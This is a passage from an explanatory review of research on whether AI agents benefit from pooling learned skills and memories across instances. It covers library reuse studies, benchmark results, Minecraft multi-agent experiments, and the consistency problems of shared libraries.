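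Experiments with people have given mixed results. Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search a grid for the point with the highest payoff, and found that groups did better when information had fewer steps to travel, even on complicated grids. They thought this was because people copied each other only partly and inaccurately, which preserved some variety.

### Agents that start out alike

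He and colleagues repeated this experiment with 16 instances of gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI. Over 15 rounds, each instance chose points on a grid with payoffs from 0 to 100 and saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The researchers tried eight networks, which differed in the average number of steps between instances.

The instances chose the exact centre of the grid for 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so the group learned about one point instead of 16. When He and colleagues added a sentence telling the instances to choose their first point at random, the average payoff rose by 9.44 points. The choice of network made a difference of less than 3 points. With random starts, groups did slightly better when information had fewer steps to travel, and the results didn't support Lazer and Friedman's prediction that slower networks would do better on harder grids. But every instance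 had three neighbours in every network, so the experiment didn't compare sharing with isolation.

The instances also copied each other more than people did. With random starts, 86% of their later choices were close to a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, their choices were 2 or 3 squares apart on average, compared with 10 for people. He and colleagues tested only one model and one set of instructions, so other models may behave differently. Still, the result weakens the diversity argument for isolation, because sixteen instances that never communicated would also have started at the centre. Different users and tasks give instances in ordinary use some variety, but where their work is similar, a developer may have to add variety on purpose.

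Chen and colleagues observed a similar lack of variety outside the laboratory. For a month in early 2026, they followed websites where AI agents post messages to each other. Many of these agents were built on OpenClaw, the personal assistant that SkillClaw was designed for. The largest site, Moltbook, had 167,963 registered agents. Many agents had arrived at nearly the same memory design, with a file of selected long-term memories, daily logs, notes on particular tools, and separate files for skills.

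OpenClaw comes with most of that design already in place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence may come from this shared starting point rather than from shared learning, although some posts did propose and debate alternatives. The evidence is also informal, because one person coded the posts, the researchers ran their own agents on the sites, and people could post as if they were agents.

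Other research suggests limiting contact between agents rather than eliminating it. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that groups of agents writing scientific proposals produced more varied ideas when they worked in separate subgroups, with only modest differences in quality. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reviews research on groups of people and AI agents and concludes that moderately sparse networks of agents do best, because useful information can still spread while mistakes spread less.

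What the members of a group share may also matter. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) found that people in tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. By that reasoning, agents should share facts freely and be slower to share methods. Protecting confidentiality requires the reverse, because a company's secrets are more often facts, such as a 7% discount, than general methods, such as how to match payments. Facts already widely known outside the company, such as the layout of a bank's export, are the safest to share on both counts.

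## Are stored abstractions reused, and do they help?

Sharing facts or methods is worthwhile only if agents later find the stored entries and do better because of them. Every proposal for a shared library assumes that they will. But finding and reading entries also takes time or tokens, and can take more than the entries save.

### The utility problem

Researchers ran into this in the 1980s. Steven Minton's planning system, PRODIGY, derived rules from its own successes and failures to guide later searches, such as which step to try first in a certain situation. PRODIGY had to compare each rule's conditions with the current situation to determine whether the rule applied, so every rule took up time even on problems where it was useless. As the rules accumulated, checking them could take longer than the searches they shortened. This is the utility problem, described earlier for library entries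 that slowed a search for programs.

Minton's remedy was to estimate what each rule was worth:

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

PRODIGY used the problem that had produced a rule to estimate how much time the rule would save each time it applied. As it worked, it measured how often the rule applied and how long it took to check whether the rule applied. It deleted rules with negative utility, meaning those that took more time to check than they saved.

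Soar, another system of the period, stored the result of each subproblem it solved as a rule called a chunk. Milind Tambe and Allen Newell found that some chunks were very slow to check. If a chunk has five conditions and each could refer to any of 20 invoice lines, Soar may have to consider 3.2 million combinations (20⁵). Soar could therefore solve a problem in fewer steps and still take longer. Tambe, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom later restricted how chunks could describe a situation, which kept checking fast but made the chunks less general.

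For today's agents, much of the work of checking stored skills is reading text. A description in the Agent Skills format takes up about 100 tokens in every session, and the skills in the MUSE-Autoskill experiment shortened the median run by about 80,000 tokens. Suppose a skill for the Munich company's invoices saves that much and the company needs it in one session out of ten. Its utility is 80,000/10 − 100, or 7,900 tokens per session. If the skill goes into a library shared by every company, where it is useful in only one session in 5,000, its utility is 80,000/5,000 − 100, or −84 tokens per session.

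Pooling can therefore turn a useful entry into a net loss. The compression sum in the case for shared programs doesn't show this, because it leaves out the tokens an entry takes up in sessions that ignore it. A loss of 84 tokens is tiny, but a library with a million such descriptions would add 100 million tokens to every agent's context, so a large library has to show each agent only a few entries.

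Minton's formula also does not account for errors. The unreliable heating skill in the MUSE experiment would have had negative utility even if reading it had used no resources.

### Libraries that were hardly used

Early research on libraries for language models mostly reported accuracy, which doesn't show whether the library affected it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counted reuse in two mathematics systems whose developers had reported higher accuracy.

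LEGO-Prover writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Its prover attempts the problems, while its evolver proves lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones), saves them in a library and tries to make them more useful. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted a lemma as reused if it appeared word for word in at least two successful proofs. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas. It gave the prover 1,233 of them in its successful attempts, and exactly one appeared in two proofs. When the researchers searched only for the lemmas' names, in case the prover had changed the wording, the count rose to six.

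TroVE answers questions with short Python programs. It writes 15 programs for each question: five ignore the library, five create a new function and five use an existing one. It picks the best by majority vote. Its libraries ended up with only 15 functions. Across 3,201 test questions, correct programs reused a function that checks for prime numbers twice and one that checks for perfect squares once.

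To find out where the gains came from, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped TroVE from using its library but kept the 15 attempts. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0% on number theory, and it also rose in two of the other three subjects they tested. They concluded that TroVE's advantage came from making many attempts and taking a vote. They also gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, so that problems could not share lemmas. It then solved only one fewer of the 12 problems, probably because it could still use Isabelle's feedback to correct its own failed lemmas. Twelve problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit from sharing.

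LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that lemmas can help as examples to imitate, even if the prover never copies them. A second study, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), tested this by measuring how much of a lemma's wording would have to change for it to fit into a proof. The lemmas that the prover had seen resembled parts of its proofs more closely than other lemmas did, so it evidently made some use of them. But they were no more likely than the others to resemble parts of two different proofs, so the prover was using each lemma only once.

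The study also compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler system that asks the model to write the proof directly. With both GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover did better when the two systems had the same number of attempts. But each of its attempts used about 6 times as much computing with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini. When both systems used the same amount of computing, LEGO-Prover's advantage almost vanished or reversed.

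| Model and share of the test problems | Simpler system | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

These studies are good evidence that the two libraries didn't cause the reported gains, but weaker evidence against libraries in general. Competition problems may have little in common beyond what Python already provides, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected of TroVE's test questions. DreamCoder, whose tasks had more in common, did build new programs out of old ones. The studies also used old models. Future studies of libraries should report how often agents reuse the entries and should give the alternative the same budget.

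Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that language models could use a good library but had trouble writing general entries for one. They expected better results from libraries written by people.

### Skills written by people and by models

Newer models do benefit from skills that people have written. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist over an hour. It tested 18 combinations of model and agent program, with three attempts at each task. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

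The skill writers worked independently of the benchmark, and reviewers rejected any skill that gave away a task's answer. But the reviewers also rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than skills would bring on randomly chosen tasks. Each agent also had only the skills that came with its task, so it did not have to search a large library. That search removed most of the benefit in the test The Decoder described.

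On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues told the agent to write its own skills and then use them to solve the task. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some diverted effort from the task to writing skills, and some followed skills that were wrong but confidently worded.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports results from an earlier edition of SkillsBench with 86 tasks and seven combinations. In that edition, skills written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 points, and skills that models wrote themselves lowered it by only 1.3. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which presents a method for improving skills, explains that the benchmark's tasks, instructions and skills have changed between editions, so scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. The smaller drop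 in the earlier edition therefore doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills.

The test of self-written skills also differs from pooled learning because the agents wrote the skills before attempting the task, so the skills could contain only what the model already knew or could work out from the instructions. The MUSE agent wrote its skills after successful sessions on SkillsBench tasks, and they raised its score when it repeated those tasks. The two experiments used different agents and procedures, but they suggest that a model-written skill is more likely to help if it records something the agent learned by doing the work.

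Short skills worked better than long ones. Compact and standard-length skills raised success rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, respectively, while comprehensive documentation raised them by 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills improved by only 10.1 points, compared with 18.0 for tasks with one. Some of the difference may be because the tasks varied between groups. Still, these results suggest a risk in merging hundreds of sessions into one entry, since each user's special case makes the entry longer.

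Even good skills can do harm. Success rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used, or led the agent to software it couldn't debug. They recommend that each skill include a description of when it applies and a simpler alternative.

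### What agents keep for themselves

Continual-ARC, another benchmark from 2026, tests whether an agent gets better at a task when the task returns, which SkillsBench doesn't test. Agents work through a stream of small grid puzzles, and each puzzle later returns with a new input, so an agent can reuse the method but not the answer. Each wrong answer or request for a demonstration uses one unit of a 16-unit budget, and failing to solve the puzzle counts as using all 16. An agent can use fewer units on a returning puzzle only if it has kept something useful.

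*Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the results, reports on three agent programs that used GPT-6 Luna as the backbone model. One of them, Hermes, had done well with MUSE's skills. It loaded its own skill files on all 175 returns at two effort levels and on 174 at a third, but the files contained only general advice, which had no effect on how much it spent. When the three programs decided for themselves what to keep, they saved at most 1.7 points, which is practically nothing.

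On 46 of the returns, Hermes's memory retrieved something that named the puzzle. Hermes solved 52% of these and used an average of 72.7% of the budget. On the other 129, it solved 81% and used an average of 37.8%. The notes may have misled it, but it may also have written more notes about harder puzzles, so the comparison doesn't prove that memory did harm.

When the researchers instead told the agents to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, the same agents saved between 17% and 62% of what learning could have saved. This supports Chollet's preference for programs, though grid puzzles with exact rules suit programs unusually well. It also suggests that the agents could already learn usefully but had been keeping the wrong things.

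*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a different failure from the same benchmark. One agent program had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it picked six memory entries before it saw which puzzle was coming. Of the 154 times a puzzle returned and the right rule was available, the six entries included that rule only 40 times (26%). Searching after the puzzle appears would be an obvious improvement.

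Heavy use of a library is therefore poor evidence that it helps. Li notes in a survey of skill libraries that agents on Skillflow-Bench, another benchmark, could also use skills often without benefiting much. To know whether its library helps, a company has to compare agents that have it with agents that don't.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents several comparisons of this kind. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives scores for a series of questions about a database. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. Remembering what they had learned about the database substantially helped even these recent, capable models.

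In the same study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept 413 memory files and won one badge in the video game *Pokémon Red*, while the much newer Claude Fable 5 kept 10 files and won four. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, while the older one also recorded details of the screen that soon changed. But Fable 5 is a far better model in general, so it might have won more badges with any set of notes. To separate the effect of the notes from that of the model, researchers would have to give each model the other's files.

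Anthropic also had agents review their past sessions between tasks, a process it calls dreaming. In one *Pokémon* run, Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and kept getting lost. A review of the original session corrected the note, and Claude reached the next town. Without the correction, it went back and forth and never arrived.

In a larger test, according to IT之家, Claude used such reviews to build a wiki from about 350,000 company documents. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that answers to 25 questions met 53% of the grading criteria when Claude could only search the documents and 61% when it also had the wiki. With so few questions, the difference could be partly chance. Lorica adds that questions about mergers, which required facts from several documents, scored 73% for search and 87% for the wiki.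 However, maintaining the wiki takes computing power, and it can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

A simple record of earlier work can do as well as a more elaborate system. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* ranks 12 systems on 301 tasks, arranged in sequences so that earlier tasks can help with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning, where the model learns from earlier material in its prompt without changing its weights, ranked first. It scored 0.196 at an average cost of $30.43. The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored slightly lower, at 0.185, and cost more, at $38.60. This method can't support a library for thousands of users, because their sessions wouldn't all fit into one prompt.

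Outdated notes can also be worse than no notes. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which some facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that added notes but never revised or deleted them scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

### Why store what a model can work out?

A strong model may not need a library if it can solve a problem again each time it comes up. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize scored OpenAI's o3 at 3.0% in May 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% in July 2026. As far as is publicly known, GPT-5.6 Sol had no pooled library. Better models achieved far more on these puzzles in those 14 months than any library had.

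Part of that improvement may be a kind of stored experience, because developers train models on enormous numbers of solved problems, but it doesn't require instances to pool what they learn.

The usual argument for reusing stored abstractions is that working things out again is wasteful. Zhou and colleagues argue that agents that derive every procedure from scratch are slow and unreliable. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten will fail some users on a task that another instance has already solved. On ARC-AGI-2, though, cost is a weak objection to working from scratch, because Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model scored above 90% at a negligible cost per task.

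Existing library entries also become less valuable as reasoning takes less compute. In Minton's formula, the saving from an entry is the extra work an agent would do without it. That saving shrinks as models improve, but every agent still has to read the entry's description. An entry that was worth keeping for o3 may have negative utility for GPT-5.6 Sol. Maintainers should therefore re-measure entries whenever they change the backbone model.

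The SkillsBench results partly fit this argument. The six combinations that scored highest without skills gained an average of 13.4 points from them, compared with 18.2 for the other twelve. Even the top scorer without skills, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands agent program, improved from 51.5% to 67.3% with them.

One reason is that an agent can't work out some knowledge by reasoning. The examples in an ARC puzzle contain everything a solver needs, but an invoice doesn't show whether the company wants the exchange rate from the invoice date or the payment date. Someone has to tell the agent, or it has to find out from a mistake. The skills that helped most in SkillsBench often contained details of this sort, such as the quirks of a data source or the exact file format a task required. Skills raised success rates by 28.8 points in natural science but by only 9.7 in mathematics, where an agent can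 derive more of what it needs.

This reply supports memory in general more than it supports pooled learning. Only the Tokyo company's agents need to know which exchange rate it prefers, so they can keep that in private memory. Routines that a strong model can write in seconds may not be worth sharing either. The best candidates for a shared library are methods that are slow to discover but quick to check, and facts that many users need and no model can guess, such as that a bank leaves the invoice number out on refunds.

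## Does learning from other instances beat learning alone?

An agent can improve by remembering its own work, without learning from other agents. To measure what pooling adds, researchers need three groups: agents with no memory, agents with a private memory of their own work, and agents that can also use what others have learned. The gain from a shared library is how much the third group outperforms the second. Ma and colleagues had no group with private memory in the SkillClaw experiment, so their results can't separate the gain from pooling from the gain from private memory.

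### Dividing the cost of learning

In theory, pooling should help. Each bookkeeper's agent has to learn both how invoices work in general and what one particular company wants. The general part is the same for every agent, so the agents could share the work of learning it.

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked this out for neural networks that learn several related tasks and use common features of the data for all of them. The number of examples needed for each task is at most proportional to

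*a* + *b*/*n*

where *n* is the number of tasks, *a* is the number of examples a task would take if the network already had the right features, and *b* measures how complex the choice of features is. The tasks divide *b* among them, but each has to pay *a* in full. Suppose *a* is 20, *b* is 1,000, and each agent has one task.

| Agents learning together | Examples each agent needs | Examples in total |
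|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 21,000 |

Nearly all the saving comes from the first hundred agents, and the next 900 save each agent only nine more examples. This fits Patel's guess that the millionth consultant would add little. However many agents share what they learn, each still needs at least 20 examples of its own to learn things like which exchange rate its company uses.

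Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, give a similar limit for errors. If each of *n* tasks comes with *m* examples, the average error exceeds the lowest possible by at most about

*A*/√(*mn*) + *B*/√*m*

plus a small allowance for unlucky samples. The first term is the cost of learning the common features, and it disappears as the number of tasks grows. The second is the cost of learning each task's own rules, and only more examples of that task reduce it.

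For a new task, the first term becomes *A*/√*n*, so it depends on the number of earlier tasks and not on the number of examples in each. This suggests that a newcomer like the Toronto bookkeeper would gain more from many companies with a few sessions each than from a few companies with thousands each.

In a practical case Baxter mentions, a program learned from 400 Japanese characters to judge whether two images were alike, then used this measure to learn 2,600 others. But the theory assumes that the tasks have features in common. It also counts examples but not the computing that sharing takes, and it deals with trained networks, not agents that read each other's notes.

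### OpenKAGE's three agents

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of agent in Minecraft. Each group had three agents, each playing in its own copy of the same world. Every morning each agent chose its own goal, and during the day it wrote short programs to move, dig and build. An agent that died kept its belongings and carried on.

At dawn the game paused while each agent reviewed its day and sorted what it had learned. Agents kept memories of particular events and places private and shared general lessons with the group. For example, one agent kept a private note that water had washed away some of its wheat while it was irrigating a farm, and shared the lesson that digging a separate lower pit stops flooding.

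Every two days, a language model merged the agents' written lessons into a shared graph of linked ideas. It combined lessons that meant the same thing, noted which ones several agents had confirmed, and checked whether apparent contradictions came from different conditions, such as day and night.

The other agents received each code skill the next morning, unchanged and under its author's name. Only the author could revise or withdraw a skill, but the author saw how often it had failed across all agents.

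Yuan and colleagues ran each version of the system 10 times for 30 game days, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the backbone model. The hardest goals any agent reached were obtaining obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava, and using it to build a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether. To get that far, an agent needs a diamond pickaxe and an iron bucket.

| Result after 30 days | No memory | Own memory only | Own and shared memory |
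|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per agent | 27.9 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| Deaths that repeated an earlier one | 15.1 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Agents with diamond tools | 16 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Agents that obtained obsidian | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Agents that entered the Nether | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

Private memory accounts for 10.5 of the 11.7 deaths that the full system avoided, and sharing accounts for only 1.2. Based on the individual runs, the 95% margin of error on the 1.2 is about 5.4 deaths, so sharing may have had no effect on deaths.

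Sharing seems to have mattered more for obsidian, but the numbers are small. If sharing made no difference and every agent's result were independent, a gap at least as large as 6 against 2 would occur about 25% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But agents in the same group aren't independent, because they read the same library. At the group level, at least one agent obtained obsidian in 4 of 10 runs with sharing and 2 of 10 without, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 63% of the time.

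Yuan and colleagues call these milestones delicate indicators and say that 10 runs per version are too few to show which parts of the system the milestones depend on. If the true rates are the observed 20% and 7%, they would need about 100 independent agents, or at least 34 runs, per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the full system on three other backbone models. On every model, some agents obtained obsidian, while none of the 120 agents without memory did. However, they ran the private-memory version only on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the results on the other models don't show what sharing added.

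### Common and rare problems

Sharing might help with obsidian and hardly affect deaths because pooling adds most on problems that are rare for each user, as in the compression sum for shared programs. An agent can learn from its own first death if it keeps meeting the same hazard, but to survive a hazard it meets only once, it has to learn from another agent's death.

When agents had no memory, more than half of their deaths in Minecraft repeated an earlier one, with the same cause in nearly the same place. Private memory is well suited to preventing these repeats. Few agents got close to obsidian, so another agent's experience was more likely to contain something new. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* similarly reports that its system, ShareMem, improved on users' own memories mainly when a user had no relevant experience. Larger pools of memories didn't always help.

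Fewer deaths may also just mean that agents took fewer risks. The agents that died least, 11.6 times on average, shared lessons but had no private memories of events and places, and none of them obtained obsidian.

### Merging, reuse and cost

Yuan and colleagues also tried sharing the written lessons word for word, without merging them. No agent obtained obsidian or entered the Nether, and 14 of 30 made diamond tools, compared with 21 when agents shared nothing. Chance could explain the difference in diamond tools, but the result doesn't support the idea that any sharing is better than none.

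The gap in obsidian between merged and unmerged lessons, 6 against 0, would arise by chance about 2% of the time if agents were independent, and 9% of the time if groups are counted instead of agents. The experiment therefore gives somewhat better evidence for merging lessons than for sharing them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the unmerged library did worse because it repeated similar events and left little room for advice on what to do next.

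On each of the four backbone models, between 62% and 65% of the agents' skill calls went to a skill that another agent had written. In LEGO-Prover, by contrast, lemmas almost never appeared in more than one proof. But for each agent, the other two had written about two-thirds of the library, so agents would have used each other's skills at roughly the same rate if they had ignored who wrote them.

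Other agents' skills were no less reliable than an agent's own. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 5.6% of calls to other agents' skills produced an error, compared with 6.9% for the agent's own, though a call without an error may still fail to achieve its purpose. Sharing also didn't reduce the number of skills agents wrote. They wrote about 44 each with sharing and 40 without, so an isolated agent may have written its own version of much of what it would have borrowed.

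The full system made 21% more model calls than agents without memory, processed about 4.2 times as much text and took 1.6 times as long to run. Most of this extra computation comes from having a memory, and sharing adds fairly little if agents already review their own work. Compared with agents that had only their own memory, the full system made 9% more calls, and merging the lessons accounted for about 9% of all the text it processed.

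A larger group should learn faster if the theory applies. Yuan and colleagues tried groups of three, five and eight agents on a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and all three made about the same progress. They ran each group size only once, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Passing the library to newcomers

In the test most like the Toronto bookkeeper's situation, Yuan and colleagues gave a new group the library that another group had built over 30 days. The group that built the library ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the new group ran on GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers compared three runs that started with the library to three that started with nothing.

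| Result after 30 days | Empty library | Inherited library |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per agent | 25.7 | 19.7 |
| Experience points per agent | 237.8 | 329.1 |
| Agents that found diamonds | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Agents that obtained obsidian | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

All the results favoured the inherited library, although nine agents per group is a small sample. The results also suggest that written lessons and code can help an agent with a different backbone model, for which CoMIC provided only weak evidence.

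But the three runs all inherited the same library, so they can't show how well a typical library would work. All the worlds were also identical, so any location left in the library would have helped the new group but would be useless in a different world. Yuan and colleagues told the language model that merged the lessons to leave out coordinates, but no software checked that it did. Real users don't all work in the same environment, and *MemCo* (2026), which presents another system for sharing agents' experience, notes that the value of shared experience can depend on the receiving agent's environment.

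### Agents that rewrite their own code

A more expensive experiment found a much larger gain from sharing. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that improve themselves by changing their own software, such as the tools they use to search and edit files. Its baseline was the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which each new agent has one parent and learns only from that parent's record, so useful changes in one line of descent never reach another.

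In the new system, agents work in pairs. Each reads both agents' code changes, test results and attempts at unsolved tasks, then produces a new version of itself. Weng and colleagues ran the older system for twice as many rounds so that both systems produced the same number of new agents. Each system cost roughly $13,000 to run on one benchmark and $1,500 on the other.

| Benchmark | Isolated lines | Shared experience |
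|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The agents' histories suggest how sharing helped. Weng and colleagues identified nine changes that had improved performance on SWE-bench Verified. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them, and the best agent from the isolated lines had five. The isolated lines had also discovered the other four, but in branches that didn't lead to their best agent.

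This is the best evidence that pooling can beat isolation with equal resources, but it has weaknesses. Weng and colleagues report one score per system on each benchmark, without margins of error. Their system also chooses parents by its own rule, which favours unusual agents as well as successful ones. That rule makes agents less likely to settle on one approach too early, and it may account for some of the gain.

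The agents in each experiment also had the same goal. A better tool for editing files helps every agent that works on the same benchmark. Companies that use an agent for bookkeeping differ much more in what they want from it, so a change that helps one may be useless or harmful to another.

### When private memory did better

Agents with different jobs may have less to learn from each other. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, gave teams of agents a series of 100 coding tasks and compared three ways of arranging their memory: a private memory for each agent, one memory shared by the team, and a hybrid. In the hybrid, agents kept their records of past tasks private but shared the general procedures they had drawn from them.

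| Memory | Quality of the work | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.24 | 48.01 |
| Private | 49.68 | 49.43 |
| Shared | 46.79 | 48.62 |
| Hybrid | 46.52 | 46.92 |

The overall score also reflects how well the team coordinated and how its performance changed over the series. Private memory did best on both measures, and work quality was lower with shared or hybrid memory than with no memory. The hybrid arrangement, which is the most like OpenKAGE's, did worst.

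Wu and colleagues think the agents' roles explain this. Some agents divided up the task, while others wrote, corrected or checked code. An agent that corrects code may retrieve advice that only makes sense for one that divides up tasks, which can hinder its work.

The differences are small, and the comparison used only one model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, on one kind of task. These agents also worked together, so they could exchange information during a task even when their memories were private. Agents serving separate users can't, so pooling might help them more. Still, the result shows that agents with access to more experience can do slightly worse.

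Another of their experiments shows why comparisons need equal token budgets. On 16 research tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent scored 57.78 overall and a team of five scored 62.57, but the team used more than five times as many tokens. A single agent might have done as well if it had used the extra tokens to check its work or try again. Wu and colleagues cite researchers who argue that one agent can often replace a team of identical agents with little or no loss in performance.

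### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares pooled and isolated learning on equal budgets for real users with different needs. A company that runs agents for many customers could make that comparison.

Suppose 400 companies agree to take part. The researchers would randomly assign 200 to have agents that learn only from their own company's sessions. They would divide the other 200 into ten pools of 20, each with its own library. With ten pools, the researchers could see how much the results vary from one library to another. One large pool would be a poor test, because a single lucky discovery or bad entry would affect all 200 companies.

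Both groups would use the same backbone model and the same total compute budget. The pools' budget would have to cover collecting sessions, merging lessons, testing entries and reading them. If this took 9% more compute than private memory, the isolated agents would get an extra 9% to use as they liked, for instance on longer reviews of their own sessions.

The companies should bring their ordinary work, with its differences in software, language and accounting rules. If the researchers chose overlapping tasks, they would build in the result they were looking for. Accountants who didn't know which group an agent belonged to could judge the finished work.

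The results should separate problems that are new to a company from ones its agent has met before. If the argument about rare problems is right, pooling will help mostly with the new ones. Its advantage should also be largest in the first weeks and for companies that join late. It should shrink as isolated agents build up their own memories. An average over the whole year could hide both effects.

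A useful third group would be companies whose agents each receive a finished library from one other company. If these agents did as well as the agents in the pools, a service could give everyone a single good library instead of collecting sessions from all its customers. If the pools did better, that would support the theory's prediction that a library improves when it draws on many different users.

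Cursor already gives different versions of its coding model to different users and compares the results. A test of pooled learning could use the same basic method, but it would also need an unusual step: keeping some agents from learning from other customers' sessions for long enough to see how much they can learn by themselves.

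## Keeping a library consistent when many instances change it

In such an experiment, agents from 20 companies would keep changing one library for a year. Even if every agent worked carefully and nobody tried to corrupt the library, it could still go wrong in several ways.

### Two instances edit one entry

Suppose the Munich and Tokyo agents both open version 4 of the invoice skill at the same time. The Munich agent adds a rule about credit notes and saves version 5. The Tokyo agent, still working from version 4, adds that yen amounts have no decimals and saves its copy over Munich's. The rule about credit notes disappears without an error message. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating agents, reports a test in which four agents wrote to the same item at once and only the last save was kept. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

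The library can reject a save if the entry has changed since the agent opened it. The agent then has to redo its edit on the new version. This works well as long as edits to the same entry are rare. If an edit takes ten minutes to write and test, and other agents save one edit an hour to that entry on average, there is a 15% chance that the entry has changed in the meantime. If they save one a minute, a change is almost certain, and an agent that tests its edits thoroughly may never save one.

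OpenKAGE prevents conflicting edits by letting only a skill's author revise it. But if a Munich company's agent wrote the skill, that agent would have to fix even faults that occur only in Tokyo, and nobody could correct the skill if the company left the service. A central agent that merges everyone's edits, like SkillClaw's evolver, avoids both problems, although corrections have to wait for the next merge.

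Merging can also fail when two edits change different lines. Suppose the Munich agent changes the skill to store amounts in cents, and another agent, assuming amounts are in euros, adds a rule that flags any amount above 1,000,000 for review. The merge keeps both edits, and the skill now flags every invoice above 10,000 euros.

### An entry changes under others that call it

Suppose the library also has a skill for finding late payments. The skill calls the date routine to get an invoice's issue date, then adds 30 days to get the due date. The Chicago agent's user needs the due date printed on the invoice, so the agent changes the routine to return that instead. The routine passes its own tests, but the late-payment skill now adds 30 days to the due date, so a payment that is four weeks late appears to be on time.

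To catch this, the library can run the tests of every entry that calls the routine before it accepts the change. This takes a lot of computation when many entries call the routine. If 400 entries call it and each has 20 tests, one edit requires 8,000 test runs. The library also needs a record of which entries call the routine, which is hard to compile if a written skill only mentions the routine in passing. Many entries also have no tests, including most of the skills that the MUSE agent wrote.

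The late-payment skill could instead specify that it always uses version 4 of the routine. This is called version pinning. It protects the skill from harmful changes but also keeps out corrections. Pins can also conflict if a skill that uses version 4 passes its dates to one that expects dates from version 5.

People who copy a skill into their own project in effect pin it to that version, and few update it later. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, compared 18,463 skills from the skills.sh registry with 23,199 skills in ordinary software projects and found 3,709 cases of reuse. About 70% of these were nearly word-for-word copies. Developers never modified 53% of the reused skills after adopting them, and they rarely adopted later registry updates. If a registry skill misread yen amounts, most copies would probably still do so after its author had fixed the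 original.

### Entries that hold in different conditions

Two agents, one at a company in Munich and one at a company in Tokyo, might each add their company's exchange-rate rule to the shared library. One rule uses the rate on the invoice date, and the other uses the rate on the payment date. If the library keeps only one of them, the other company gets wrong totals.

Rules in the library may also change back and forth. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a rule for extracting numbers from documents that a system kept revising as new cases arrived. The rule first shifted towards keeping units, as in "10 mg", then towards dropping units that the question already mentioned, and then shifted again for currencies. Each revision responded to a real case, but the system handled cases one at a time.

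*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes that newer facts replace older ones. This works well when a bank changes the layout of its export, because the old layout no longer exists, but badly for exchange rates, because every company would have to follow whichever agent had written last.

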